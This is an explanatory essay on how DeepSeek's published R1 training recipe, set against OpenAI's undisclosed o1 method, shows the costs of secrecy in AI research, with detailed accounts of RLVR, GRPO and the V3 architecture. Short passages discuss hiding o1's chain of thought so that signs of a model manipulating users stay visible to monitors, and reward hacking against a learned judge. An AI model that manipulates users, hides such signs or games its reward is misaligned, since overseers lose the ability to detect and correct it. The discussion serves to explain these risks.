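# What the open release of DeepSeek's reasoning-model recipe in 2025 showed about the costs of secrecy

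## What a published training recipe can show about the cost of secrecy

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. On tests of mathematics and programming it matched o1, a model that the American company OpenAI had launched in September 2024 without disclosing how it was trained. DeepSeek published its training method in a paper and put the finished model online for anyone to download. For about four months, researchers outside the leading companies had known that a model like o1 was possible but not how to make one. Comparing that period with the one after DeepSeek published its method gives a rough measure of how much the secrecy had held them back.

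This kind of secrecy was fairly new. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) reported that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) observed that companies increasingly left such findings unpublished for commercial reasons.

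### From base model to reasoning model

R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which means they write out their working at length before they answer. A school problem can show how a developer gets a model to do this. The problem is to add up all the multiples of 3 between 1 and 100, and the answer is 1,683.

The developer starts with a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Given the problem, a base model may produce 1,683, a wrong number, or another exercise, since worksheets list one exercise after another. It does better if it first writes some intermediate text: the largest multiple is 99, so there are 33 of them, they average 51, and 33 × 51 = 1,683. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) recounts that earlier researchers had got ordinary models to produce it by adding "Let's think step by step"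 to the question.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one way to train the habit into a model. People write worked solutions to many problems, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. DeepSeek's researchers objected that SFT needs a large supply of human-written solutions, and that a model that copies these solutions can hardly improve on them.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't require a worked solution, so the developer supplies only the problem and its answer, 1,683. The model writes several attempts (sixteen per question, in DeepSeek's case), and a short program compares each final answer with the right one. One attempt might use the average and another might add all thirty-three numbers one by one, and both receive a reward of 1. An attempt that counts thirty-four multiples arrives at 1,734 and receives 0. The training algorithm then makes the model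 more likely to produce the text of the successful attempts and less likely to produce the text of the failed one. Because the program checks only the final answer, an attempt that makes two mistakes and reaches 1,683 by luck receives the same reward as a sound one. The method is also of little use where no program can recognise a right answer, as with a poem.

Put as a formula, the developer looks for the model that maximises the average of

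v(q, o) − β · D

over problems q and the answers o that the model writes to them. Here v is the score from the checking program, D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version of itself, and β sets the price of drifting. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI published two months before R1. They took the objective that developers already used to train chatbots on human preferences and put a checking program where the learned model of those preferences had been. They used it late in training and on a small scale, with roughly 10,000 prompts according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook that describes this stage as a precursor of R1. DeepSeek, for an experimental version called R1-Zero, applied the same idea straight to a base model with no SFT beforehand.

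### Weights, recipe and data

Bostrom pointed out that openness has several dimensions and that each comes in degrees. For a language model, it matters a good deal whether a company publishes the weights, the recipe or the data.

The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open releases, defines open-weight models as systems whose parameters anyone can freely download and adapt. With the weights, outsiders can run the model on private machines, read every chain of thought in full, examine what happens inside the network and train the model further. They can also use its answers to train a smaller model, which is called distillation. Weights are much less help for building the next model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*,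 that stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would do little for China without the underlying recipe.

A training recipe describes the algorithm and its settings, the kinds of data, the order of the stages, and what the developers tried without success. Outsiders who have the recipe, a base model and enough chips can train a new reasoning model. They can also change one step at a time to see which steps matter, which is more useful for science.

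Without the training data (the problems, answers and example texts), a failed reproduction is hard to interpret, because the recipe may be wrong or the substitute data may be worse. Outsiders also cannot check whether the training data included the test questions.

DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its recipe, but not the datasets or training code, as Hugging Face's *Open-R1* noted in announcing a project to rebuild both. In the Open Source Initiative forum thread *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a commenter concluded that R1 therefore failed the initiative's definition of open-source AI. R1's release was more open than o1's but less open than that of the Allen Institute's Tülu 3. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that the institute shared Tülu 3's weights, recipe, datasets, training code and evaluation tools.

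### What secrecy costs the people outside

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method or finding that lets its holder train a better model, or train one more cheaply. Keeping it secret harms outsiders in three ways: some research never gets done, some work gets done twice, and some claims can't be checked from outside.

Secrecy prevents research only when someone has the skill, money and interest to do it but not the information. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that groups without industrial-scale computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the leading systems, and a published recipe does not change that.

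The missing research would not necessarily have made AI safer, either. Bostrom noted that when a company hides its system, outsiders cannot work on making it safer or more powerful. He gave two reasons why safety might lose more. Developers get frequent, objective feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe, so wishful thinking about safety lasts longer without outsiders to correct it. Outsiders also have less to gain privately from making the system more powerful, so they may put more of their effort into safety, which benefits everyone. Bostrom was speculating, but R1's release makes his argument partly testable, because researchers can check how much of outsiders' work with the model was on safety.

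Duplicated work is easier to define. It is work that a team would have skipped had it known another team's result. If two laboratories each spend a month finding out that the same idea fails, one of those months is wasted. Repeating a published experiment to check it is useful and doesn't count as waste. Bostrom listed less duplication among the gains from giving up trade secrecy. Failures probably account for much of the duplication, because a successful product shows outsiders that some method works, while they see nothing of a failed attempt.

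*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) draws on computer security to explain the problem with claims that nobody can check. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a military cipher should stay secure even after the enemy had obtained the system. Hall and colleagues grant that hiding a design makes an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on it. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and outside scrutiny has helped engineers find flaws and learn from one another's. They extend the point to customers and to people whose lives an AI system affects, who need some assurance that a company's description of its product is true. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caution that open code improves security only if people actually study it and developers promptly repair it. Likewise, publishing a training recipe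 lets outsiders check a company's claims but doesn't ensure that anyone will.

### The case for secrecy

The oldest argument for secrecy, which Bostrom traced to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is that a firm has less reason to pay for research if it cannot keep its ideas to itself for a while. Bostrom did not find this decisive. Copying takes time, so even a firm that publishes has a head start. Firms also do research to keep up with the field, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He also distinguished a general rule of openness, which might reduce investment everywhere, from one firm's decision to publish, which leaves other firms' incentives mostly intact. DeepSeek's release was one firm's decision, so it cannot show how much OpenAI would spend on research if every company had to publish.

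Aschenbrenner's argument is about rivals, and he put numbers on it. He estimated that better algorithms make a given amount of computing power go about half an order of magnitude further each year, a factor of roughly three, so two years of undisclosed progress would be worth ten times the hardware. He reckoned that American export controls on chips raise costs for Chinese laboratories by perhaps a factor of three, which equals about one year's worth of secrets. He also expected the supply of text for training base models to run short, which would leave a country stuck unless it had methods for getting past the shortage, such as reinforcement learning. He published this on 4 June 2024, three months before OpenAI launched o1. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that the essays' forecast of imminent human-level AI rested on assumptions that needed scrutiny,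 but the arithmetic about secrets does not depend on when such AI arrives. A greater difficulty for the argument is that Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default if they could guard their secrets, yet a Chinese laboratory published a working reinforcement-learning recipe about seven months after the essays appeared.

Aschenbrenner also told a story from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably sustain a chain reaction, and the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded him, with difficulty, not to publish. Early the next year Walther Bothe in Heidelberg made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would not work. With no published figure to check against Bothe's, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers the error that doomed it. Secrecy does harm in the same way, by leaving an outsider's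 mistake uncorrected. Whether that counts as a benefit depends on who the outsider is, and a laboratory that publishes nothing withholds its findings from university safety researchers as well as from rivals.

Both writers connect secrecy with safety because a lead gives a developer time for safety work. Bostrom gave the example of a very advanced system that needs six months of extra work to make it safe after it is otherwise complete. A developer far ahead of the field can take the six months, but one in a close race may have to choose between doing the work and staying in front. Aschenbrenner similarly contrasted a lead of one or two years with one of a month or two. But Bostrom thought this problem would arise mainly near the end of the race, and that in the near term it would probably be beneficial for a single developer to be somewhat more open about basic research. People who accept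 his whole analysis can still disagree about R1, depending on how close to the end they think the race was in January 2025.

Misuse is a separate worry, and it applies more directly to weights than to recipes, since anyone who holds the weights can strip out the safeguards. Barnett and Scher extend the worry to recipes, arguing that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of the riskiest methods. Publication is also hard to undo. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes data, algorithms and trained models as easy to share and usable by one person without depriving another, which makes them harder to control than chips.

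None of these writers has a figure for the cost of secrecy. Aschenbrenner argued that America would do better to accept a 10% slowdown from tighter security than to lose its whole advantage to theft, but the 10% was an illustration. The forum post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* claims that security able to withstand a state would slow safety and capabilities research "a lot". Barnett and Scher, who favour strong protection, list the costs of protective measures among their open research questions, but their examples are about access for research and delays to government projects. They do not cover what a whole field loses when it cannot read the results, and R1 has some bearing on that question.

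### Four causes in one experiment

A natural experiment is an event that nobody arranged for research but that changes people's circumstances abruptly enough for researchers to compare before and after. R1's release qualifies because it came on a known date and reached everyone at once. The experiment is imperfect because outsiders in 2025 had four advantages they had lacked a year earlier, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

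| What outsiders had | Since when | Evidence that it made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's recipe | January 2025 | Teams train base models by RLVR, use no output from R1, and see similar gains |
| R1's weights | January 2025 | The work needs R1 itself, either to examine it or to train smaller models on its answers |
| Strong open base models, above all the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba | 2024 | The recipe succeeds on Qwen and does much less for other base models of similar size |
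| The knowledge that o1 worked | September 2024 | Teams with no access to DeepSeek's paper arrive at a similar method |

DeepSeek released the recipe and the weights together, so the date of a later project doesn't show which of the two it relied on. To find out, one has to check what each project used. A team that fine-tunes a small model on R1's answers has benefited from the weights and might never have needed the recipe.

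The base models are the most troublesome of the four. If the training text for Alibaba's Qwen models already contained a lot of worked mathematics, a little reinforcement learning may have been enough to bring out that ability, and the gains would come largely from data that Alibaba has not published. Researchers can test this by running the recipe on a base model whose training text is public and checking what it had already seen. They can also keep Qwen and corrupt the reward, for instance by assigning it at random. If the scores still rise, rewarding correct answers did not cause the increase.

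Outsiders already knew from o1 that a reasoning model could be built, which makes it harder to isolate what they learned from DeepSeek's recipe. That knowledge was valuable because they knew the effort was worthwhile, but they still didn't know which of a dozen plausible methods to use. If they spent late 2024 on other approaches and dropped them in February 2025, they learned something from the recipe that they had not learned from o1's existence. The episode can show what outsiders lacked, but it is only indirect evidence of what OpenAI had, because OpenAI did not publish a recipe for o1 that outsiders could compare with DeepSeek's step by step.

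The factors in the last two rows of the table were in place before those in the first two. From September 2024 to January 2025, outsiders had good base models and the example of o1, and from November they had a small-scale account of RLVR in *Tulu 3*, but they had neither DeepSeek's recipe nor R1's weights. Those few months are the nearest thing to a control group. Comparing the number of papers published before and after the release can't distinguish a project that began in October 2024 and would have succeeded in March 2025 without DeepSeek's help from one that the release made possible. Dated notes and code histories can sometimes show which is which.

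## September 2024 to January 2025: what outsiders knew about OpenAI's o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. The launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), says that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. o1's best-known result was on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. It solved 74% of the 2024 problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

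The most useful part of the post for other researchers was a pair of plots. One showed o1's AIME accuracy against the computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it against the computing power o1 used to think before answering. Accuracy rose smoothly in both. The computing axes were logarithmic, so steady gains in accuracy required repeatedly multiplying the computing power.

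OpenAI left out almost everything a developer would need to build a model like o1. It did not name the algorithm or the base model, or say what earned a reward, what problems it had used or how long it had trained. In December it published a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks. Synthesis AI's *Large Reasoning Models*, an overview of the attempts to copy o1, notes that the card was almost entirely about evaluations and confirmed only that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning. Three of o1's developers gave a talk that OpenAI posted on 4 October 2024. The talk's summary mentions reinforcement learning, breaking problems into sub-steps and correcting errors, all of which the launch post had already covered.

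### The hidden chain of thought

OpenAI published a few examples of o1-preview's chains of thought, but users saw only the model's summary of its reasoning. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) counted eight examples and measured their length. The longest, on a mathematics problem, was 18,751 tokens (words or pieces of words), while one on a reading-comprehension question was 757. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked where the model reconsidered.

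OpenAI's main reason for hiding the rest was monitoring. A company might one day want to read a model's chain of thought for signs that the model was manipulating the user. Training the chain to look acceptable could remove those signs without stopping the manipulation. OpenAI therefore said it could not train the chain to follow policy or please users, and it did not want to show users a chain without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, without saying how much each mattered, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

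This is hard to reconcile with another passage of the same post, in which OpenAI reported that o1-preview had become safer because the company had integrated its policies for the model's behaviour into the chain of thought. OpenAI may have taught the model to think about the rules without penalising chains of thought that ignored them, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

### Why outsiders expected search and graded steps

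Many researchers guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible solutions. To add up the multiples of 3 below 100, for example, the model might propose three first steps: add the numbers one by one, pair them up, or multiply their count by their average. A second network would score the proposals, and the program would extend the promising ones, going back to another branch when one led nowhere. A common algorithm for this is Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo had used to beat champions at the board game Go. The algorithm repeatedly follows the tree to a promising unfinished branch, adds possible next steps there, estimates how well they will turn out, and passes the estimate back to every earlier step on the path. After a fixed number of rounds, it takes the step it has visited most often.

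Search would have explained why o1 improved with more thinking time, since a program that explores more branches has more chances to find a right answer. There had also been rumours since November 2023, when reports leaked of an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve certain mathematical problems. In September 2024, Nathan Lambert, who led the later stages of model training at the Allen Institute for AI, guessed that Q* had been a tree-of-reasoning search for very good solutions. His Interconnects post, *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, also described o1 as "doing an online search for the user". Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* presented o1 as the most general merger so far of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning.

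A tree search needs a way to score unfinished solutions, and OpenAI had published a method. In "Let's Verify Step by Step", Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people mark the individual steps of mathematical solutions, then trained a process reward model on the marks. Such a model would accept the step "the largest multiple is 99" and reject "so there are 34 of them", whereas an outcome reward depends only on the final answer, 1,734, which is wrong. A process reward model could also catch a solution that reaches the right answer through two mistakes.

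*Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes evidence that the choice of reward model mattered. When a program generated more and more solutions to a problem and kept the one with the highest score, a reward model that judged whole solutions eventually stopped helping, while a process reward model did not run into that limit.

Lightman then worked on o1, and the launch post contained a further hint. OpenAI had raised o1's AIME score to 93% by drawing 1,000 solutions to each problem and ranking them with "a learned scoring function". It did not disclose whether that function scored steps or whole solutions. The hint also did not show that OpenAI had used process rewards in training, because the ranking came after o1 had finished writing, and o1 had scored 74% with a single attempt and no ranking.

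A simpler guess was that o1 had learned by imitation. If a reasoning model's chains of thought contain false starts and corrections, a developer could collect solutions of that kind and use them for supervised fine-tuning. Such solutions were hard to find, because textbooks print the clean solution and leave out the wrong turns. A developer could instead have people write down their full thought process, have two models debate each step, use a program to turn a search tree into prose, or prompt o1 for solutions.

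### Attempts to rebuild o1

Qin and colleagues, mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, started work when o1 launched and in October reported on their first four weeks. They did not expect to match o1. They published their failures as well as their successes to reduce the world's "total collective cost of trial-and-error".

The team used tree search to generate long solutions for a model to imitate. A model with 7 billion parameters proposed several next steps at a time, and a reward model graded them. With three options at each of ten levels, the last level alone would contain 59,049 steps, so the team kept only the best few at every level. The public reward model they tried first graded steps in hard problems poorly, so they replaced it with o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. A program then traced a path through each finished tree, following some wrong branches and backtracking.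 Models trained on the raw record of these paths did badly, so the team had GPT-4o rewrite it as connected prose.

This produced 327 training examples. A model trained on them scored 47.0% on 500 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions, compared with 38.6% when it was trained on 327 direct solutions from the same trees. With a different starting model, the scores were 42.8% and 34.8%. Qin and colleagues called learning from the whole exploration the most crucial part of o1 they had decoded, but admitted they lacked the evidence to verify their account of how o1's long chains worked. The comparison shows that exploratory solutions made better training examples than direct ones for a small model, but not how OpenAI got o1 to explore.

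Their last experiment came closer to what DeepSeek would publish. They drew 20 answers to each of about 12,000 problems and trained each model to prefer the answers whose final result was right. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 47.2% for one model and from 42.8% to 44.0% for the other. This was a single round on a fixed set of answers, whereas RLVR has the model keep producing new answers as it improves. The team called the result exploratory and left fuller reinforcement learning for later. A reader in October 2024 would have concluded that the trees were the promising part.

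By 22 November the same laboratory had found a shortcut, which it described in the second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024). It used distillation, fine-tuning a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on tens of thousands of o1's long answers. The model then solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. Huang and colleagues said their model surpassed o1-preview, but a one-problem lead could easily be luck. OpenAI has since withdrawn o1-preview from its developer interface, so outsiders can no longer rerun the test there.

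Huang and colleagues were uneasy about their own success. They argued that a model trained this way could not surpass the model it learned from, that laboratories were widely using the shortcut without admitting it, and that students who learned to copy o1 would not learn to do research. To press other groups to disclose more, they scored seven attempts to replicate o1 for transparency, out of 100. Skywork o1, from the Chinese company Kunlun, received 0, and R1-Lite, an early version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, received 20. Huang and colleagues gave their own laboratory's two papers 76 and 79. Their checklist gave extra points for documenting a search algorithm, on the assumption that a copy of o1 would have one.

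Other teams used search while the model was answering questions. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source toolkit, combined a process reward model with guided search and improved results on MATH by roughly 10%. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (2024), Jiang, Chen and colleagues at Renmin University of China used one copy of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model to propose steps and another to score them. They wanted labels for individual steps but found them too costly to produce, so they trained the scoring model on whether final answers were right. They reported large gains on four sets of mathematics problems. They also observed that OpenAI had not disclosed its core technology, that most attempts to uncover it imitated AlphaGo, and that none had yet reached o1's level. *Towards Large Reasoning Models*, a survey from January 2025, also found process rewards and tree search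 among the open projects it reviewed.

In their roadmap, Zeng and colleagues at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to deduce o1's design from what OpenAI had released, without reporting new experiments. They reasoned well about the answering stage, where they concluded that o1 mostly wrote a longer chain of thought instead of searching among many solutions. The chains OpenAI had printed looked like one attempt under continual revision, and searching a tree of such long solutions would take a lot of computation. OpenAI's plot also showed accuracy still rising as o1 used more computation to answer. If o1 had relied on a reward model to guide a search, accuracy should eventually have fallen, because reward models misjudge text unlike their training data and a long enough search finds text that they wrongly score highly.

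They guessed the opposite about the training stage, where they thought OpenAI had probably used search to find good solutions for o1 to learn from, and process rewards to guide it on mathematics and code. They also considered training without search, as in RLVR, but argued that long answers can go wrong in so many ways that plain sampling might be too inefficient. This was a reasonable worry, and only an expensive training run could settle it.

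### What was already in print

The basic loop of R1's training was more than two years old. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, which Qin and colleagues cite as early work on models that improve through their own explanations. In STaR, the model writes out its reasoning for many problems, the developer trains it on the attempts that reach the right answer, and the process repeats. The model learns nothing from failed attempts, which is the main difference from the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used.

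DeepSeek had published its algorithm, GRPO, in the DeepSeekMath paper in February 2024, seven months before o1. PPO, the older standard method, trains a second network to estimate the reward an answer is likely to earn. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same question with one another, which saves the memory the second network would need. The paper was known among people trying to copy o1, and Qin and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model from it.

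RLVR had been public since November, when Tülu 3 used it in a small role, and there was a sign that it could do more. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, relays Lambert's finding that longer RLVR training produced models that wrote phrases like "wait, let me check my work". Qin and colleagues had built elaborate trees to get that behaviour into their training data, but these models developed it without being given examples. The primer doesn't treat this as decisive, and notes that a developer could also use automatic checks to train a process reward model and then train the reasoning model against that.

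Before the end of 2024, two previews, R1-Lite from DeepSeek and QwQ from Alibaba's Qwen team, showed that companies other than OpenAI could build models like o1. Outsiders learned less from them about the method. Huang and colleagues gave R1-Lite 20 points, all for describing its evaluation and none for data, method or open resources.

People had even proposed roughly the right combination of methods. Synthesis AI quotes a guess by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati about a system he called "GPTGo". It would treat whole chains of thought as moves in a game, use problems with known answers to judge success, and use reinforcement learning to work out which chains deserved credit. Apart from some added search when answering, this is close to how R1-Zero works.

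### Missing ideas or missing evidence

Lambert changed his mind about whether o1 used search before DeepSeek published anything on R1's training. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, published in Interconnects on 4 December 2024, he argued that OpenAI had presented o1 in a way meant to make people think it searched, when it actually wrote one long chain of thought. He had believed in the search himself in September, so his account is better evidence of the confusion than of OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI's launch post attributes o1's abilities to reinforcement learning on the chain of thought and doesn't mention tree search. Outsiders inferred tree search from leaks, OpenAI's older papers and comparisons with AlphaGo.

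OpenAI's silence still misled people, whether or not OpenAI meant it to. One sentence on whether it had graded o1's reasoning steps could have spared several teams weeks of work on process rewards. But by December Lambert had worked out from public material that o1 probably did not search a tree when answering, and so had Zeng and colleagues. Guesses about o1's training lasted longer because people could not test them against public material. Those guesses may even have been right, since R1 shows only that a developer can train a reasoning model without search or process rewards.

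The day after R1's release, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* that the field had previously had no founding paper on reasoning models, only "potentially misleading blog posts". But he thought the first two stages of R1's training scaled up ideas that people had already discussed at length. The scale was new. R1-Zero went through thousands of reinforcement-learning updates, while Lambert's own team had normally run hundreds for Tülu 3 and only about 50 for the largest models it was then preparing. These counts are not strictly comparable, because one update can draw on more or fewer answers, but nobody had published a run of that length on a model of that size.

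So outsiders had the ideas but lacked evidence that the simplest of them would keep working if someone paid for a long enough run. OpenAI had that evidence, but it published the curve without the procedure that produced it, so the curve was consistent with almost any theory of o1. Small experiments could not replace that evidence and could mislead. Qin and colleagues, for example, gained eight points from their trees and almost nothing from rewarding correct answers.

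DeepSeek matched o1 with no more official information than the university teams had. Another reasoning model, Kimi 1.5, came out on the same day as R1. Knowing that o1 existed was apparently enough for a company with a strong base model and plenty of chips. DeepSeek also tried process rewards and tree search, as its paper later reported, and it had the resources to carry out the long training run even after those attempts failed. The university teams had mostly worked with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. An earlier disclosure would have spared them the work on tree search, but it would not have given them the means to train a model like R1.

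## December 2024 and January 2025: what DeepSeek published

DeepSeek published its recipe in two documents about four weeks apart. In late December, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) described an ordinary chat model, V3, and the base model it was built on. In January, *DeepSeek-R1* explained how the company had turned the same base model into a reasoning model. DeepSeek revised the January paper later in 2025, so this account follows the first version, the only one outsiders could read at the time.

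### The base model

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Each of these layers has 256 routed experts and one more that processes every token. The router scores the 256, picks the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores. The computation needed for training depends mainly on the number of parameters used per token, so this design needs much less than a conventional one of the same size. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest open conventional model at the time, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3.

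Routers tend to favour a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top eight. Each training step lowered the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raised the bias of underused ones by the same amount. On a test model with 229 billion parameters, replacing the penalty with biases raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7% to 74.5%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.3% to 67.2%.

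Latent attention reduces the memory a language model needs. A model normally stores numbers for every token it has read or written and uses them when processing later tokens. In each layer, V3 stores 576 numbers per token, compared with 32,768 for the standard design with the same dimensions. Most of the 576 are a compressed summary from which V3 can rebuild what it needs. This 57-fold saving is especially useful for a reasoning model, because a chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens and reinforcement learning requires the model to write many such chains.

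DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens at each position instead of one. In another test on a model of 229 billion parameters, this multi-token prediction raised the score on a set of programming problems from 44.5% to 53.7%, though the MMLU score again fell by about a point. A developer can remove the extra predictor after training or keep it to make the model write faster. Its predictions of the second token were right 85% to 90% of the time, which made V3 write 1.8 times as fast.

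DeepSeek also saved computing time by doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so if one value in a large table is unusually big, the rest lose most of their precision. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups so that an outlier affected only its own group. It also found that its chips kept too few digits when adding up long lists of products, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the running totals to a more precise format after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

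DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The model's experts were spread across many machines, and sending data between machines took about as long as the computation, so DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that does both at once. In February 2025 it released the code for several of these systems, including DualPipe and the routines for 8-bit arithmetic.

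DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Training the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours. Extending the length of text it could handle took another 119,000, and turning it into a chat model took 5,000. DeepSeek noted that the figure excluded earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the training of R1. On 9 January 2025, Lambert warned readers not to use the $5 million figure to judge what frontier models cost.

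After R1's release, some people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, called this implausible in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. A rough calculation supports Epoch's view. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. Spread over the chip-hours DeepSeek reported, that is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, or about a third of the H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers.

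A careful reader of the V3 report could have pieced together much of R1's method before January. DeepSeek disclosed that V3 learned to reason partly from examples written by an unreleased R1 model. In a test on an older chat model, such examples raised the score on 500 MATH problems from 74.6% to 83.2% and doubled the length of the answers. The report also included the formula for GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm. DeepSeek explained that it checked answers with fixed rules wherever it could, because rules are harder to exploit than a neural network's judgement. It did not explain how it had made the R1 model, or say whether these methods would work on a base model that had seen no worked solutions.

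### R1-Zero's prompt and rewards

DeepSeek answered the second of those questions with R1-Zero, which it trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone. A base model only continues text, so DeepSeek put every problem in the same short template, which described a user asking a question and an assistant thinking before answering. The template included instructions to put the reasoning inside one pair of markers and the answer inside another. DeepSeek left out any advice to check the work or try a second approach because it wanted to see which habits would develop on their own.

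In Interconnects, Lambert pointed out that base models often ramble without stopping, and that the template's markers gave this one a way to finish. He suspected that the same approach would fail with older base models, whose training text had not included examples of instructions and responses.

R1-Zero's training used two kinds of reward. The accuracy reward depended on RLVR's usual check of the final answer. For math problems, the model had to put its result in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could check it. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code on test cases. The format reward went to answers that kept the reasoning between its markers.

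DeepSeek decided not to use a neural network to judge whole answers or single steps. Such a judge might give high marks to a confident, tidy solution that adds up the multiples of 3 below 100 and gets 1,734 instead of 1,683. Over thousands of updates, training would push the model towards whatever the judge scores too highly, which is called reward hacking. The developer would then have to keep retraining the judge, and DeepSeek cited the extra resources and complexity as further reasons not to use one.

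### How GRPO works

GRPO turns the rewards into changes to the model. It maximises the average, over many problems, of

(1/G) Σᵢ [ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − βDᵢ ]

where

ρᵢ = π_new(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)

Aᵢ = (vᵢ − mean of v₁ … v_G) / (standard deviation of v₁ … v_G)

Dᵢ = xᵢ − log xᵢ − 1, with xᵢ = π_ref(oᵢ | q) / π_new(oᵢ | q)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | the problem |
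| G | the number of answers the model writes to it |
| oᵢ | the i-th answer, including its chain of thought |
| Σᵢ | the sum over all G answers |
| vᵢ | the reward for the i-th answer |
| π_old(oᵢ \| q) | the probability of that answer under the model that wrote it |
| π_new(oᵢ \| q) | its probability under the model as training changes it |
| π_ref(oᵢ \| q) | its probability under a reference model |
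| ρᵢ | how many times as likely the answer has become |
| Aᵢ | the advantage: how much better the answer did than the others in its group |
| clip | a function that replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range |
| ε | the clip ratio |
| Dᵢ | how far the model has drifted from the reference model |
| β | the price of drifting |

The advantage is the most important part of the update. Suppose the model tries the multiples-of-3 problem 16 times and gets it right four times. Leaving the format reward aside, the rewards are four 1s and twelve 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update therefore makes the four correct answers more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. The positive and negative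 advantages cancel out, because 4 × 1.73 equals 12 × 0.58 apart from rounding.

A correct answer counts for more when it is rarer. If only one of the 16 answers had been right, its advantage would have been +3.87, and each wrong answer's would have been −0.26. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the strength of the update from a problem is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. With k correct answers out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G, which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 for four out of 16, 0.242 for one out of 16, and 0 when all the answers are right or all are wrong.

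GRPO therefore needs a base model that already solves some of the problems some of the time. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 85% of its groups of 16 will contain no correct answer. Many groups are wasted even on an ordinary collection of problems. Bay and Yearick used recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong.

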